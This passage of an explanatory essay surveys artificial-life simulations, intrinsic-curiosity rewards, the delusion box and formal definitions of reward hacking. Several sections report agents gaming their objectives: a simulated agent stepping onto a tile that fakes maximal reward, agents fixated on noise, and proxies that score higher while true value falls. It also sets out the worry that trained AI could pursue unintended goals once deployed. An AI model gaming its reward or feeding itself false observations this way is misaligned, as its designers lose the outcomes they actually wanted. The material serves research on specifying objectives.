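Selection can even make a population worse off. In a forest of short trees, a taller mutant gets more light and leaves more seeds. Its descendants spread until every tree is tall. The trees then share the same sunlight as before, but each puts part of its energy into growing a tall trunk instead of making seeds. Biologists have found several such cases, where selection operates but average fitness doesn't rise. An engineer who wants to copy nature's criterion therefore faces the same decisions as Ruth and Owen, and also has to choose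 the competitors.

### Programs that copy themselves

An engineer can also try leaving out the fitness score. Ray (1991) objected in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that creatures in most evolutionary simulations are "not free to invent their own fitness functions", because the simulator selects and copies them by rules its designer chose. He instead built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves.

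Ray wrote one such program, 80 instructions long, and placed it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Its descendants could read and run one another's code but could not overwrite it. Copying errors changed about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, usually the oldest, although programs that made errors moved up its queue.

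Parasites began to appear within a few million instructions of running time. Changing one bit in the original program could make it measure its own length wrongly and produce offspring that were only 45 instructions long and lacked the code for copying. These short programs reproduced by running a neighbour's copying code. When Ray put them with their hosts in conditions that favoured small programs, the parasites multiplied until hosts became scarce, then declined, and the hosts recovered.

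Ray did not design any of the following relationships between programs. Some hosts of 79 instructions were immune to parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite later evolved that could infect them. Other programs exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying code, they took control of its processor and used it to copy themselves. After these hyper-parasites had driven the parasites to extinction, a 61-instruction version evolved that could reproduce only beside others of its kind. Programs of 27 instructions then evolved that sat between these neighbours and captured the processor as it passed from one to the next.

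Ray's rule for sharing processor time still affected which programs won, so it acted partly as a fitness function. Each program received small slices of processor time in turn. If all slices were the same size, short programs finished copying themselves sooner, so selection favoured them. Ray could favour long programs by making the slices grow fast enough with program length. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the original, while the largest had more than 23,000.

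Ray's longest runs of Tierra used a rule that favoured neither small nor large programs. Programs of about the original length dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within one or two million instructions, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over. Evolution continued within that range, but Ray never saw a community settle at smaller or much larger sizes. Two communities died out after their programs had grown much longer while the error rate stayed the same, probably because few copies were accurate any more. Ray called the work a first step, far short of the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period that had inspired it.

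Avida, a later system, also contains self-copying programs, but its experimenters usually give extra processor time to programs that perform certain logical operations. Programs in Avida have evolved complicated operations by first evolving simpler ones that were also rewarded. Avida is therefore weaker evidence that survival and replication are enough, because the experimenters choose in advance which abilities to reward. Without these rewards, selection mostly favours faster copying.

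### The creatures that ate their young

Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a simulation whose creatures are more like animals. They live on a flat landscape where food grows at random. Each has simple colour vision and a neural network, typically with up to about 200 neurons, that controls seven actions, including eating, mating, fighting and moving. Every action uses energy, and so does running the network. A creature that runs out of energy dies, and its body becomes food. A creature's genes determine its size, strength, lifespan and the layout of its network.

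In Yaeger's Polyworld simulation, survival was the only fitness function once a population could maintain its numbers through its own births. Before that, the simulation could use an "ad hoc fitness function", which gave creatures points for eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy left. When too few creatures remained, the program could breed new ones from the highest scorers. Some populations never needed this help. Yaeger counted a run as a failure if its population never became self-sustaining.

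The first successful population lived in a world with plenty of food and no walls. Its members ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, and met enough food and partners by chance. In a world where falling off the edge was fatal, creatures evolved to turn in circles, which kept them away from the edge. Elsewhere, creatures ran around the border. Late in life, some of their descendants stopped running and produced three or four offspring with others passing by.

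Yaeger's "indolent cannibals" are a popular example of evolution finding a loophole. These creatures stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with them, killed them and ate them, though the usual story is that they sat still and produced children in order to eat them. At that stage of the project, newborns received energy without taking any from their parents, so a colony could live on its own young.

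But Yaeger also ran a version in which dead creatures left no food, and the same kind of colony still evolved. He concluded that the main advantage of staying put was having mates nearby. His later notes, *Polyworld Movies*, emphasise the food more and describe children as "an excellent energy source". The experiment is better evidence than the recollection, so the popular story is probably right about the creatures' behaviour but wrong about its main benefit.

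After Yaeger made parents give part of their own energy to each child, the colonies became rare. In his original account, they still appeared occasionally in the corners of the world. According to the later notes, the static colonies never returned, though moving clusters did. The fault had been in Polyworld's energy accounting. The cannibals had succeeded completely by the only criterion, survival, and Yaeger worried about them because he had hoped for more interesting behaviour.

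Later, in one of the last of Yaeger's early simulations, creatures circled food while they ate it and followed one another in loose swarms, and others had learned to run from attackers. Yaeger judged them no more intelligent than the simplest living things. He also tried selecting for the complexity of a creature's neural activity instead of survival. Complexity grew to about three times the level of his other runs, but the creatures never paid much attention to food. Natural selection had also done poorly in the same setting, so this doesn't show that survival would have been the better criterion there.

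Computing power may explain some of these limits. Yaeger's larger worlds held a little over 300 creatures. Predators and long-distance foragers have evolved in more recent simulations with over 60,000 creatures, and some behaviours appeared only when the world was big enough.

### A reward for spreading genes

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, by João Abrantes and colleagues, returns to an explicit score but bases it on inclusive fitness instead of individual survival. At each step, a living agent i receives

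rᵢ = Σⱼ k(i, j),

where the sum runs over all living agents, including i, and k is the fraction of genes that two agents have in common. An agent that shares half its genes with its daughter and a quarter with one other neighbour receives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75.

When the agent dies, it receives a final reward equal to the discounted sum of its kinship with everyone alive at each later step. Unlike for the AIXI agents, the reward after death is therefore not automatically zero. An agent with a thriving family can lose little by dying, and it gains if its death helps the family enough. Calculating the final reward directly would require running the simulation far into the future after every death, so the algorithm estimates it from the surviving relatives' expected rewards.

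Abrantes and colleagues tested this on a 50-by-50 grid with five founding agents. Agents had to consume one unit of food per step, could attack their neighbours, and took half the food of any agent they killed. They could reproduce between ages 5 and 40 and died of old age at about 50. In the main experiment, each agent had a single gene and produced exact copies of itself, so any two agents were either full kin or unrelated.

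The agents first learned to find food and to attack every other agent they met. As they got better at feeding themselves, they began to reproduce, and with more relatives nearby, they killed more of their own kin. Then they learned to spare their kin, and the average lifespan peaked. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began letting younger relatives kill and eat them. The average lifespan fell, but the population grew because food passed to agents that could still breed.

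To check that the cannibalism helped, the researchers blocked all attacks within one family, and the family shrank. When they ran the same test on agents from before this last phase, the family grew. So agents trained to maximise the survival of their genes learned to give up their own lives, whereas a reward for each step alive would have trained them to stay alive.

The researchers also compared their method with CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary algorithm that adjusts a network's settings according to its overall score. Their method produced larger populations and longer lives. When they put the two best families from each method in one world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out. The comparison favoured their method, though, because CMA-ES was not made for settings where competitors keep changing, and the researchers had to use a smaller network to run it at all.

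The researchers also set the fertile ages, the maximum lifespan, the rate at which food grew and the share of food an attacker took by hand. Each agent could see its neighbours' kinship, its own position, and the sizes of its family and the whole population. Genes served only as labels for working out who was related to whom. They did not mutate or determine behaviour, which changed through learning instead. For the main results, the researchers used a denser reward that counted food collected by relatives. With the standard reward, the same four phases appeared, but less smoothly, and sometimes a family that had fallen behind disrupted the others as it caught up.

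Abrantes and colleagues describe their reward as always aligned with evolutionary fitness. But it counts expected numbers, so in principle it could rank the insects with the average of 2.25 above the steadier type that usually displaces them. The researchers recognise this kind of problem and propose another reward for future work, log(rₜ / rₜ₋₁), where rₜ is the kinship total at step t. Maximising its average would favour a high long-run growth rate instead. The idea comes from the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers and investors who want their wealth to grow without risking ruin.

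### Selected for survival without wanting it

Organisms selected for survival or reproduction don't necessarily want either. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of people who choose not to have children. People usually eat because they are hungry and have sex because they enjoy it or love someone. These motives led to children often enough among our distant ancestors, but contraception now lets people satisfy the same desires without having any. Many people do want to have children or to go on living, but hardly anyone tries to maximise the number of copies of their genes.

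The difference is easier to see in simple simulated creatures. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, evolved small networks that had to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations achieved a perfect score. An observer could predict the creatures' behaviour exactly by saying that they were trying to catch the small blocks, but would be taking that description from the selection rule. Some of the networks had only two elements between their sensors and motors, and a cascade of simple switches was enough to do the task.

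The perfect networks also differed in structure. In six of the 13 populations they contained loops, so that parts of the network affected each other in both directions, while in the rest signals passed only forwards. Albantakis argues that only a network with loops forms a unified entity for which a goal could mean anything. That claim depends on integrated information theory, which many researchers dispute. Even if the theory is wrong, it was impossible to tell from a perfect score whether a network had loops. Loops were more common in a harder version of the task that required more memory, so the environment can influence a creature's internal organisation without fully determining it.

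Some AI safety researchers treat human evolution as a warning about trained AI systems, because people did not make genetic success their aim even after learning about genes. They think an AI system could likewise behave well throughout training, become much more capable, and then act on goals that had only happened to match the intended ones. They expect abilities to carry over to new situations more reliably than good aims, because mistaken beliefs and bad plans lead to noticeable failures in any situation, but nothing similar corrects an aim that the designers didn't intend.

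Critics question whether natural selection and AI training are similar enough for the analogy to hold. Natural selection acts on genomes, and a genome builds a brain that learns for decades from its own pleasures and pains. AI training adjusts a network's behaviour much more directly, so raising a child may be a closer comparison than the evolution of a species. Defenders of the analogy reply that a genome's effects include all the learning it makes possible, and that selection acts on the whole result.

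Others doubt that evolution optimised for anything in the relevant sense. A network learning to recognise handwritten digits has a fixed set of examples and a count of errors to reduce, whereas an organism's fitness depends on its competitors and surroundings, and biologists define fitness differently for different purposes. This weakens the claim that humans were optimised for one precise target. It weakens the example of contraception less, because a person who has no children and does nothing to help relatives have more would have low fitness under any of the definitions above.

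Our ancestors also had no concept of genes, so selection could hardly have given them a desire to spread theirs. Language models learn from text that describes many of the goals their developers have in mind, so training can build on concepts of those goals in a way that evolution could not. Training might still reinforce another goal that earns the same score, as in the mazes where every door was red. Human evolution shows that selecting for a result can produce capable agents that don't pursue it, but we can't infer much from a single species about how often this would happen under a different process.

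Developers can also anticipate unwanted goals, look for them, change the training and start again, whereas natural selection could not anticipate contraception. Researchers who defend the analogy generally accept this, but doubt that current methods use this advantage well enough. Some who share their worry about AI treat the comparison with evolution only as an illustration, and base their case on arguments about what any capable agent would have reason to do.

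## Can "learn" be written as a formula?

For "learn", Ruth gave the robot a point for each patch of floor it had mapped, and Owen gave it points for better predictions of the next sensor reading. Researchers have turned ideas like these into intrinsic rewards, which an agent computes from its own observations and predictions. Extrinsic rewards, such as a point for each pellet, come from a task. Many systems add the two as rᵉ + βrⁱ, where rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward and β sets how much rⁱ counts. An agent told only to learn receives only rⁱ, so its behaviour depends on which formula its designer picks for rⁱ.

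### Three rooms

Suppose the robot can be in any of three rooms. In the dark room, nothing ever happens. In another, a screen shows flips of a coin that the robot knows is fair. The third has a coin of unknown bias, and the robot starts by assuming that every probability of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The table gives the expected score for one observation in each room.

| Criterion | Dark room | Fair coin | Unknown coin, 1st flip | Unknown coin, 10th flip |
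|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct prediction | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Prediction error or entropy (bits) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Learning progress (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

If the criterion is correct predictions, the robot goes to the dark room and stays there, because its predictions there are always right. Even if it had learned the unknown coin's exact bias, it would predict the coin correctly only 75% of the time on average.

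Prediction error reverses this preference by rewarding surprise. One common formula is −log p, where p is the probability the robot gave to what it then observed. With logarithms to base 2, each flip of the fair coin scores 1 bit. The unknown coin also scores 1 bit on the first flip, but the robot then begins to learn which side is more likely and expects less surprise from it. The fair coin still scores 1 bit on every flip, so the robot ends up watching the screen.

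Entropy is the surprise that the robot expects, given its own beliefs. It matches the average prediction error here because the robot's beliefs are accurate. If the robot wrongly believed that the fair coin came up heads 90% of the time, the entropy would be 0.47 bits per flip, but the average error would be 1.74 bits. Rewarding either quantity keeps a robot with accurate beliefs at the screen.

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the robot's beliefs. Before flipping the unknown coin, the robot considers a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance equally likely. After one head, it should consider the 90% chance nine times as likely as the 10% chance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones is 0.28 bits. The other 0.72 bits of surprise came from randomness, which learning cannot remove. All the surprise in a flip of the fair coin comes from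 randomness, so that flip scores 0 and the robot goes to the unknown coin.

Learning progress is the fall in prediction error. The robot expects 1 bit of error on the unknown coin's first flip and 0.92 on its second, so the first flip earns 0.08. Later flips bring the total to 0.28 bits, the most the robot can expect to earn from one coin. Information gain has no such limit. It reaches about 4.4 bits after 1,000 flips and keeps growing, though ever more slowly, as the robot estimates the coin's bias to more decimal places.

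### The noisy television

Researchers call the attraction of the fair coin the noisy-TV problem, after an imaginary agent that sits in front of a television showing static. Prediction error can still work well where there is little randomness. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used it to train agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, without showing them the score. With one way of summarising the screen, the agents scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks earns points and also leaves more complicated patterns, which are harder to predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange their games so that players who look for something new also make progress.

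Their agents also learned to avoid dying, although they were not rewarded for surviving. Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so death only sent an agent back to the start. The agent had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so returning there brought little reward. An agent would have had no such reason to avoid an unfamiliar kind of death.

The researchers tested the noisy-TV problem in a nine-room maze, with a reward for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents given only that reward never found the room, but agents also rewarded for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. A better model of the television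 wouldn't have helped, because even a perfect model's average error equals the entropy of what it is predicting.

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, describe these agents as switching channels for ever, a stronger claim than Burda and colleagues made. Savinov's team found a worse failure when they put agents in randomly generated mazes with no task reward and measured how much of each maze the agents covered. Agents without a curiosity reward covered 191 units on average, while agents rewarded for prediction error covered only 72. The second group spent their time firing their weapons, which changed the picture in ways they couldn't predict, until they ran out of ammunition. When the researchers removed the firing action, coverage rose only to 87. After watching videos of the agents, the researchers suspected that they were staying close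 to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most.

They proposed rewarding an agent for observations that would take more than a few steps to reach from anything in its memory of the current episode. A new television channel is one step from the old one, so the agent gets no reward for switching. These agents covered 475 units. But this reward measures distance travelled, so in the three rooms the robot would get it for walking to a distant dark room just as it would for finding an unknown coin.

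A Pokémon-playing agent described in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) fell into a similar trap. Its designers rewarded novelty, which at first helped it get out of the starting room and outdoors. It then stopped to watch animated flowers and waves, whose random combinations kept producing new images. Reaching the next town would have taken more effort for the same reward. The agent was vulnerable because it saw individual pixels. A more abstract description of the screen might hide the flowers, but *AI Finds A Way* warns that the agent could then find another source of endless novelty in that description.

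### Paying for progress

Rewarding improvement is an old remedy. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, proposed both prediction error and the fall in prediction error as rewards. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared the two rewards on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half had a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agents explored for 35,000 steps as a neural network learned to predict the patterns. The researchers then measured the network's error on the half with fixed patterns, averaged over five runs.

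| What the agent is rewarded for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting cells it has rarely visited | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Error above an estimated noise level | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

Guessing grey for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error learned nothing useful about the learnable half. It had spent almost all its time among the random patterns.

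Rewarding the fall in error helped a great deal, but the agent still did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang blame its measure of progress, which compares the error on a single pattern just before and just after the network trains on it. Training on a random pattern moves the network's prediction slightly towards that pattern, so the error falls and the agent gets a small reward, even though the network has learned nothing that helps it predict the next random pattern.

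Their own method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the error that will remain in each cell after learning. The reward is the current error minus this estimate. With the unknown coin, the same subtraction gives 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits on the first flip, so the method in effect estimates information gain. Estimating how hard a cell is to predict was much easier than predicting it. Within 400 steps, the critic's estimate was within 5% of the right value for the random half. Agents using this method spent 71% of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement. Bhaskara and Wang tested the method only on this small grid.

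Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tried a similar approach in larger environments. They trained a second network to predict the error that the previous version of the model would have made, and rewarded the agent when the current version's error was lower. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, their agents reached 1,434 on average when one wall showed random pixels, the most of any method tested. Without noise, a method based on distance from past observations did slightly better than theirs.

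They also measured what share of a simulated car's possible positions and speeds each method visited. When one action produced random readings, coverage fell from 91% to 13% for a version of prediction error limited to what the agent can control, but only from 77% to 67% for learning progress. A method that rewards disagreement among several models covered 91% without noise and 61% with it. Learning progress's six-point lead over that method in the noisy version is smaller than the variation between its five runs. Learning progress does seem to resist noise, but this may come with less exploration when there is no noise.

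Hou and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. The proof doesn't show that a larger reward always comes from a more informative observation, since rewards could be well above that lower bound.

Researchers now routinely test new rewards against noise, including noise that the agent can switch on. In *CIG* (2026), which studies a version of information gain, one action repaints the floor of a maze in random colours. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) lets an agent choose among image-sorting tasks in which 0% to 75% of the labels are irreducibly random. The agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) visited every cell of a 256-by-256 grid despite a noisy region. Random noise is therefore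 a much less serious obstacle than in 2018, at least in test environments, where researchers add the noise themselves and so can easily define it.

Even without noise, learning progress can reward the robot twice for learning the same thing. Suppose the robot learns to predict a reading, so its error falls from 1 to 0. It then forgets while learning something else, and the error returns to 1. If it relearns the reading, it has earned 2 points for knowledge worth 1.

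Bhaskara and Wang try to discourage forgetting by adding up the changes in error over everything the agent has visited. The robot would then lose a point when it forgot. But when it returned, it would add a second copy of the reading to its history, so relearning would earn 2 points and the total would again be 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. Under either rule, an agent that could control what it forgot might gain points by forgetting and relearning. Counting each distinct reading once would remove this gain, but the designer would have to decide when two readings are the same.

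### Agents that seek knowledge

Laurent Orseau and colleagues studied the same choice between surprise and information in ideal agents modelled on AIXI. Like AIXI, a knowledge-seeking agent considers every environment a program could simulate, but it receives no external reward. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) distinguishes an entropy-seeking agent, which maximises how unpredictable its observations are under its current beliefs, from an information-seeking agent, which maximises how much it expects those beliefs to change.

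In a world without randomness, these two agents maximise the same quantity. Suppose the robot knows that a screen shows a fixed sequence of heads and tails, but not which sequence. It learns something about the sequence from each result it can't predict, so 1 bit of surprise is also 1 bit of information. If the results come from a truly random coin instead, they are still surprising but give the robot no information. The entropy-seeking formula therefore relies on an unstated assumption that the world has no randomness.

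In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built simplified versions of these agents and put them in small grids. In an experiment he called "hooked on noise", two entropy-seeking agents stayed with a source of noise and did not explore, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. In theory, an information-seeking agent given unlimited time learns to predict its environment perfectly.

Leike and Hutter prove that, for a finite lifetime, an ordinary computer with unlimited running time can approximate nearly optimal behaviour for both kinds of agent in a weak sense. It can keep revising its answer until the answer is close to right, but nobody can tell when that has happened. It cannot compute the exact versions. Practical systems such as the critic replace the set of all programs with one neural network, so they can only register learning that this network can do.

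### The delusion box

All these rewards depend on observations, so an agent might earn more reward by changing its observations than by exploring. Ring and Orseau studied this with an imaginary device, the delusion box. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a rule that turns the real observation into the one it receives. The rule could leave the observation unchanged, or replace every image with a picture of a full battery.

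*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) sets out Ring and Orseau's argument about an agent that seeks reward. Suppose a working box gives the agent the maximum reward of 1 per step, and the agent can earn 0.5 per step without using it. The agent assigns probability P to the box working. Using the box is then worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most 0.5P + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent earns the maximum if the box doesn't work. The box is the better choice once P is above two thirds. Ring and Orseau argue that exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary, so the agent will eventually choose the box.

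They reach the same conclusion for two other agents. A goal-seeking agent can use the box to show itself the observation that counts as reaching its goal. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each correct prediction, can use the box to make every observation identical, so it no longer has to find the dark room.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently choose the box, though it might try the box to find out how it works. Once the agent knows what a rule does, applying that rule can't add information to the real observation and may remove some. For example, if the box turns both heads and tails into heads, the agent learns nothing about the coin. An entropy-seeking agent is still vulnerable to the fair coin, because the flips are real observations.

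Hibbard says that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". The claim about P seems to be one that needs more work, because an agent becomes confident that the box works only if it explores enough to find and test it. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI doesn't always explore enough to correct its initial beliefs. An AIXI that initially believed strongly that the box was dangerous might never touch it. The conclusion is plausible for an agent that already knows about the box, but less certain for one that has to discover it.

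Aslanides built a working example with an agent that sought reward. The agent, which could plan six steps ahead, was searching a grid for a dispenser of rewards when a special tile came within that range. Stepping on this tile would make all the agent's later observations maximally rewarding. The agent went straight to the tile and did not resume its search for the dispenser.

Hibbard's own solution is to score the state of the world according to the agent's learned model, instead of scoring its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be happy, not to see pictures of happy dogs. An agent with this kind of goal would have no reason to fool itself. Hibbard supports the idea with two simple examples, not a general proof. The approach also requires the designer to describe what matters well enough for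 the agent to find it in its model.

For this design, Hibbard suggests that the agent first learn about its environment, then switch to its real goal once its predictions are good enough.

### Which knowledge is worth having?

Information gain avoids the dark room, the fair coin and, mostly, the delusion box. But it ignores how useful the information is, and better measurement can't solve that. Suppose the robot knows that the charger is equally likely to be in either of two corners. Finding out which one gives it exactly 1 bit. Seven flips of the unknown coin give it slightly more than 1 bit on average. If checking the corners takes as long as seven flips, the robot scores higher on average by flipping the coin, even when its battery is running down.

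Owen could make information about the charger count ten times as much as information about coins. He would then be deciding what the robot should know, and would have to set a weight for everything else in the building too. He could instead value information by how much it improves the robot's chances of survival. That would send the robot to the charger, but learning would then be only a means to survival.

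Information gain also depends on how the agent describes the world. In one of Aslanides's experiments, the information-seeking agent treated each square of a ten-by-ten grid as having its own unknown chance of giving a reward. After 200 steps, it had long since visited every square it could reach, but it kept exploring because it could still improve its estimates slightly. A robot that describes its workshop pixel by pixel could likewise spend years studying the grain of the floorboards. This wouldn't be an error by the formula's standard, because the robot would still be learning about them.

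Other intrinsic rewards have the same gap. Empowerment, for example, measures how much an agent can influence its future, but not whether that influence is useful.

### Letting agents choose their own goals

Gershman suggests giving up the search for one final objective and letting agents keep choosing new ones. He calls the rule for choosing them a subjective function, because the score it gives a goal depends on what the agent currently expects. In his version, a goal is a state of the environment, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for being in that state. The agent pursues goals it expects to turn out better than it had estimated.

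The score for a goal is the expected discounted sum of reward prediction errors. Most terms cancel, leaving V − V̂, where V is the value the agent would obtain by pursuing the goal and V̂ is its current estimate of V. The estimate must stay fixed while the agent calculates the score.

| Goal for the robot | Actual value V | Estimate V̂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the charger, which it does every day | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
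| Climb a ramp that it has barely tried | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Reach the ceiling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Get through a door that it wrongly thinks is open | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 |

The robot should practise on the ramp. Once it can climb the ramp reliably, its estimate rises to the true value, the score falls to zero, and it moves on. It ignores goals it has mastered and goals that are impossible. Gershman argues that this would lead to open-ended learning without a designer having to list the goals.

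He also argues that the rule is hard to cheat. An agent that made every state rewarding would come to expect the reward, and its score would fall to zero. It could keep its estimates low by learning slowly, but it would then obtain less value. How well this works depends on the weight given to actual value relative to surprise, and Gershman suggests that differences in this weighting might explain why some people deceive themselves more than others.

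The locked door is a more serious problem if the robot is meant to learn. Trying the door would correct a large mistake, but doing so has a negative score, so the robot should avoid it. Gershman points out that people behave like this too. Those at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. He prefers his rule to one that rewards errors in either direction, because the latter could lead an agent to seek out unpleasant surprises. But which doors don't open may well be the most useful thing a robot could learn about a building.

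A practical agent would also have to predict its own mistakes. If it knew V exactly, it would use V as its estimate and the score would always be zero. It therefore needs some way to tell that it is probably underestimating the ramp. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and leaves open whether it would work with a very large number of possible goals.

Some of his supporting evidence comes from children's play. Researchers told four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, and most took one within easy reach. When the researchers suggested making a game of it, the children tended to choose pencils they had to jump for. This fits the idea that children choose goals that teach them about their abilities, but it also fits the simpler explanation that children enjoy jumping.

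Researchers have also trained language models on tasks that the models set themselves. In Absolute Zero, a method from 2025, one model writes short programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. The model's reward for writing a puzzle is 1 − p, where p is the share of its attempts that succeed, but it gets nothing for a puzzle it never solves. A puzzle that it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75, and one that it solves nine times out of ten earns 0.1. In R-Zero, another 2025 method, one copy of a model writes questions for a second copy to answer, and the first copy's reward is highest when the second is right about half the time.

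These rewards measure difficulty as a substitute for learning. A question that asks for the result of a random coin flip would have a success rate of one half however long the model trained, so R-Zero's formula on its own would give it the highest reward. Absolute Zero prevents this by running each program more than once and rejecting any that gives different results. It also restricts the model to code that a computer can check, which decides in advance what kind of knowledge counts.

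## What does an optimiser do when its criterion leaves the goal open?

Many of the formulas for "survive" and "learn" are misspecified and give their highest scores to behaviour such as watching a fair coin or using a delusion box. A better optimiser only finds that behaviour sooner. A better optimiser doesn't fix an underspecified criterion either, because when wanted and unwanted behaviour score equally, the outcome depends on the training data and on which behaviour the optimiser learns more easily.

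### When a higher score means a worse result

Reward hacking happens when an agent raises its score on a proxy and does worse by the measure its designers care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer what they describe as its first formal definition. They compare a true reward function with a proxy, and write J(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

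J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. If no such policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and a policy change that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table lists the points for each room in that order.

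| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? | What the proxy gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Nothing |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Nothing |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone |

The proxy can leave out the kitchen without harm, but not both the kitchen and the bedroom. As a rough rule, omissions are safe only if together they matter no more than the least important thing the proxy includes.

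These answers assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room on only some days, and the proxy leaves out just the kitchen. One policy cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else, so it averages 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic on half the days and the kitchen every day, so it averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first policy higher even though its true reward is lower, so the pair is hackable after all.

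Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every environment. If an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a narrow range, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so if two rewards rank policies differently, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. The result also holds among policies that score close to the maximum, because their probabilities can still vary.

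If the agent has a finite list of policies, a proxy that differs from the true reward can be safe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition that Skalse and colleagues gave for this. With two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse their order or tie them, so no safe proxy gives a different but useful ranking.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if the only misranked policy is one that no optimiser would find, such as one that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Hackability is therefore "far from a guarantee of hacking".

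*Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that proxies for complex tasks are nearly always misspecified and proposes a less demanding standard, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must correlate with the true reward while the agent follows some ordinary reference policy. It is hackable if maximising it produces less true reward than that policy did. Suppose the household robot's reference policy is to clean each room on a random half of days, which earns an average of 1.5 true points a day. If the proxy counts only points for the attic, its correlation with the total is 0.58. A robot that maximises attic points and otherwise saves effort will clean only the attic and earn 1 true point a day, so it has hacked the proxy. Cleaning the whole house would earn 3 true points and the same proxy score.

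Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the true reward covers everything people value, the reward for any narrow task is a proxy for it, and the pair will be hackable, meaning that a change in behaviour can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. "Survive" and "learn" are narrow as rewards, even though they apply almost anywhere. For example, a reward of one point per step alive gives no weight to the pellets, the walls or the people in the building.

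### What the criterion leaves out

Hackability means that a higher score could bring a worse result. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) look for conditions under which a higher score must bring a worse result. In their model, people care about several features of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually more of one feature means less of another. A robot receives a score that covers only some of the features, and it keeps raising that score as long as it can.

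In a version with two features, suppose Ruth and Owen care equally about the robot's power supply, x, and how much of the workshop people can still use, y. The robot can reach any combination of non-negative x and y for which x² + y² is at most 100. The true value is x + y, but the robot's score is x alone, because Ruth has told it only to survive.

| Power supply (the score) | Usable workshop | True value |
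|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 9.8 | 2 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

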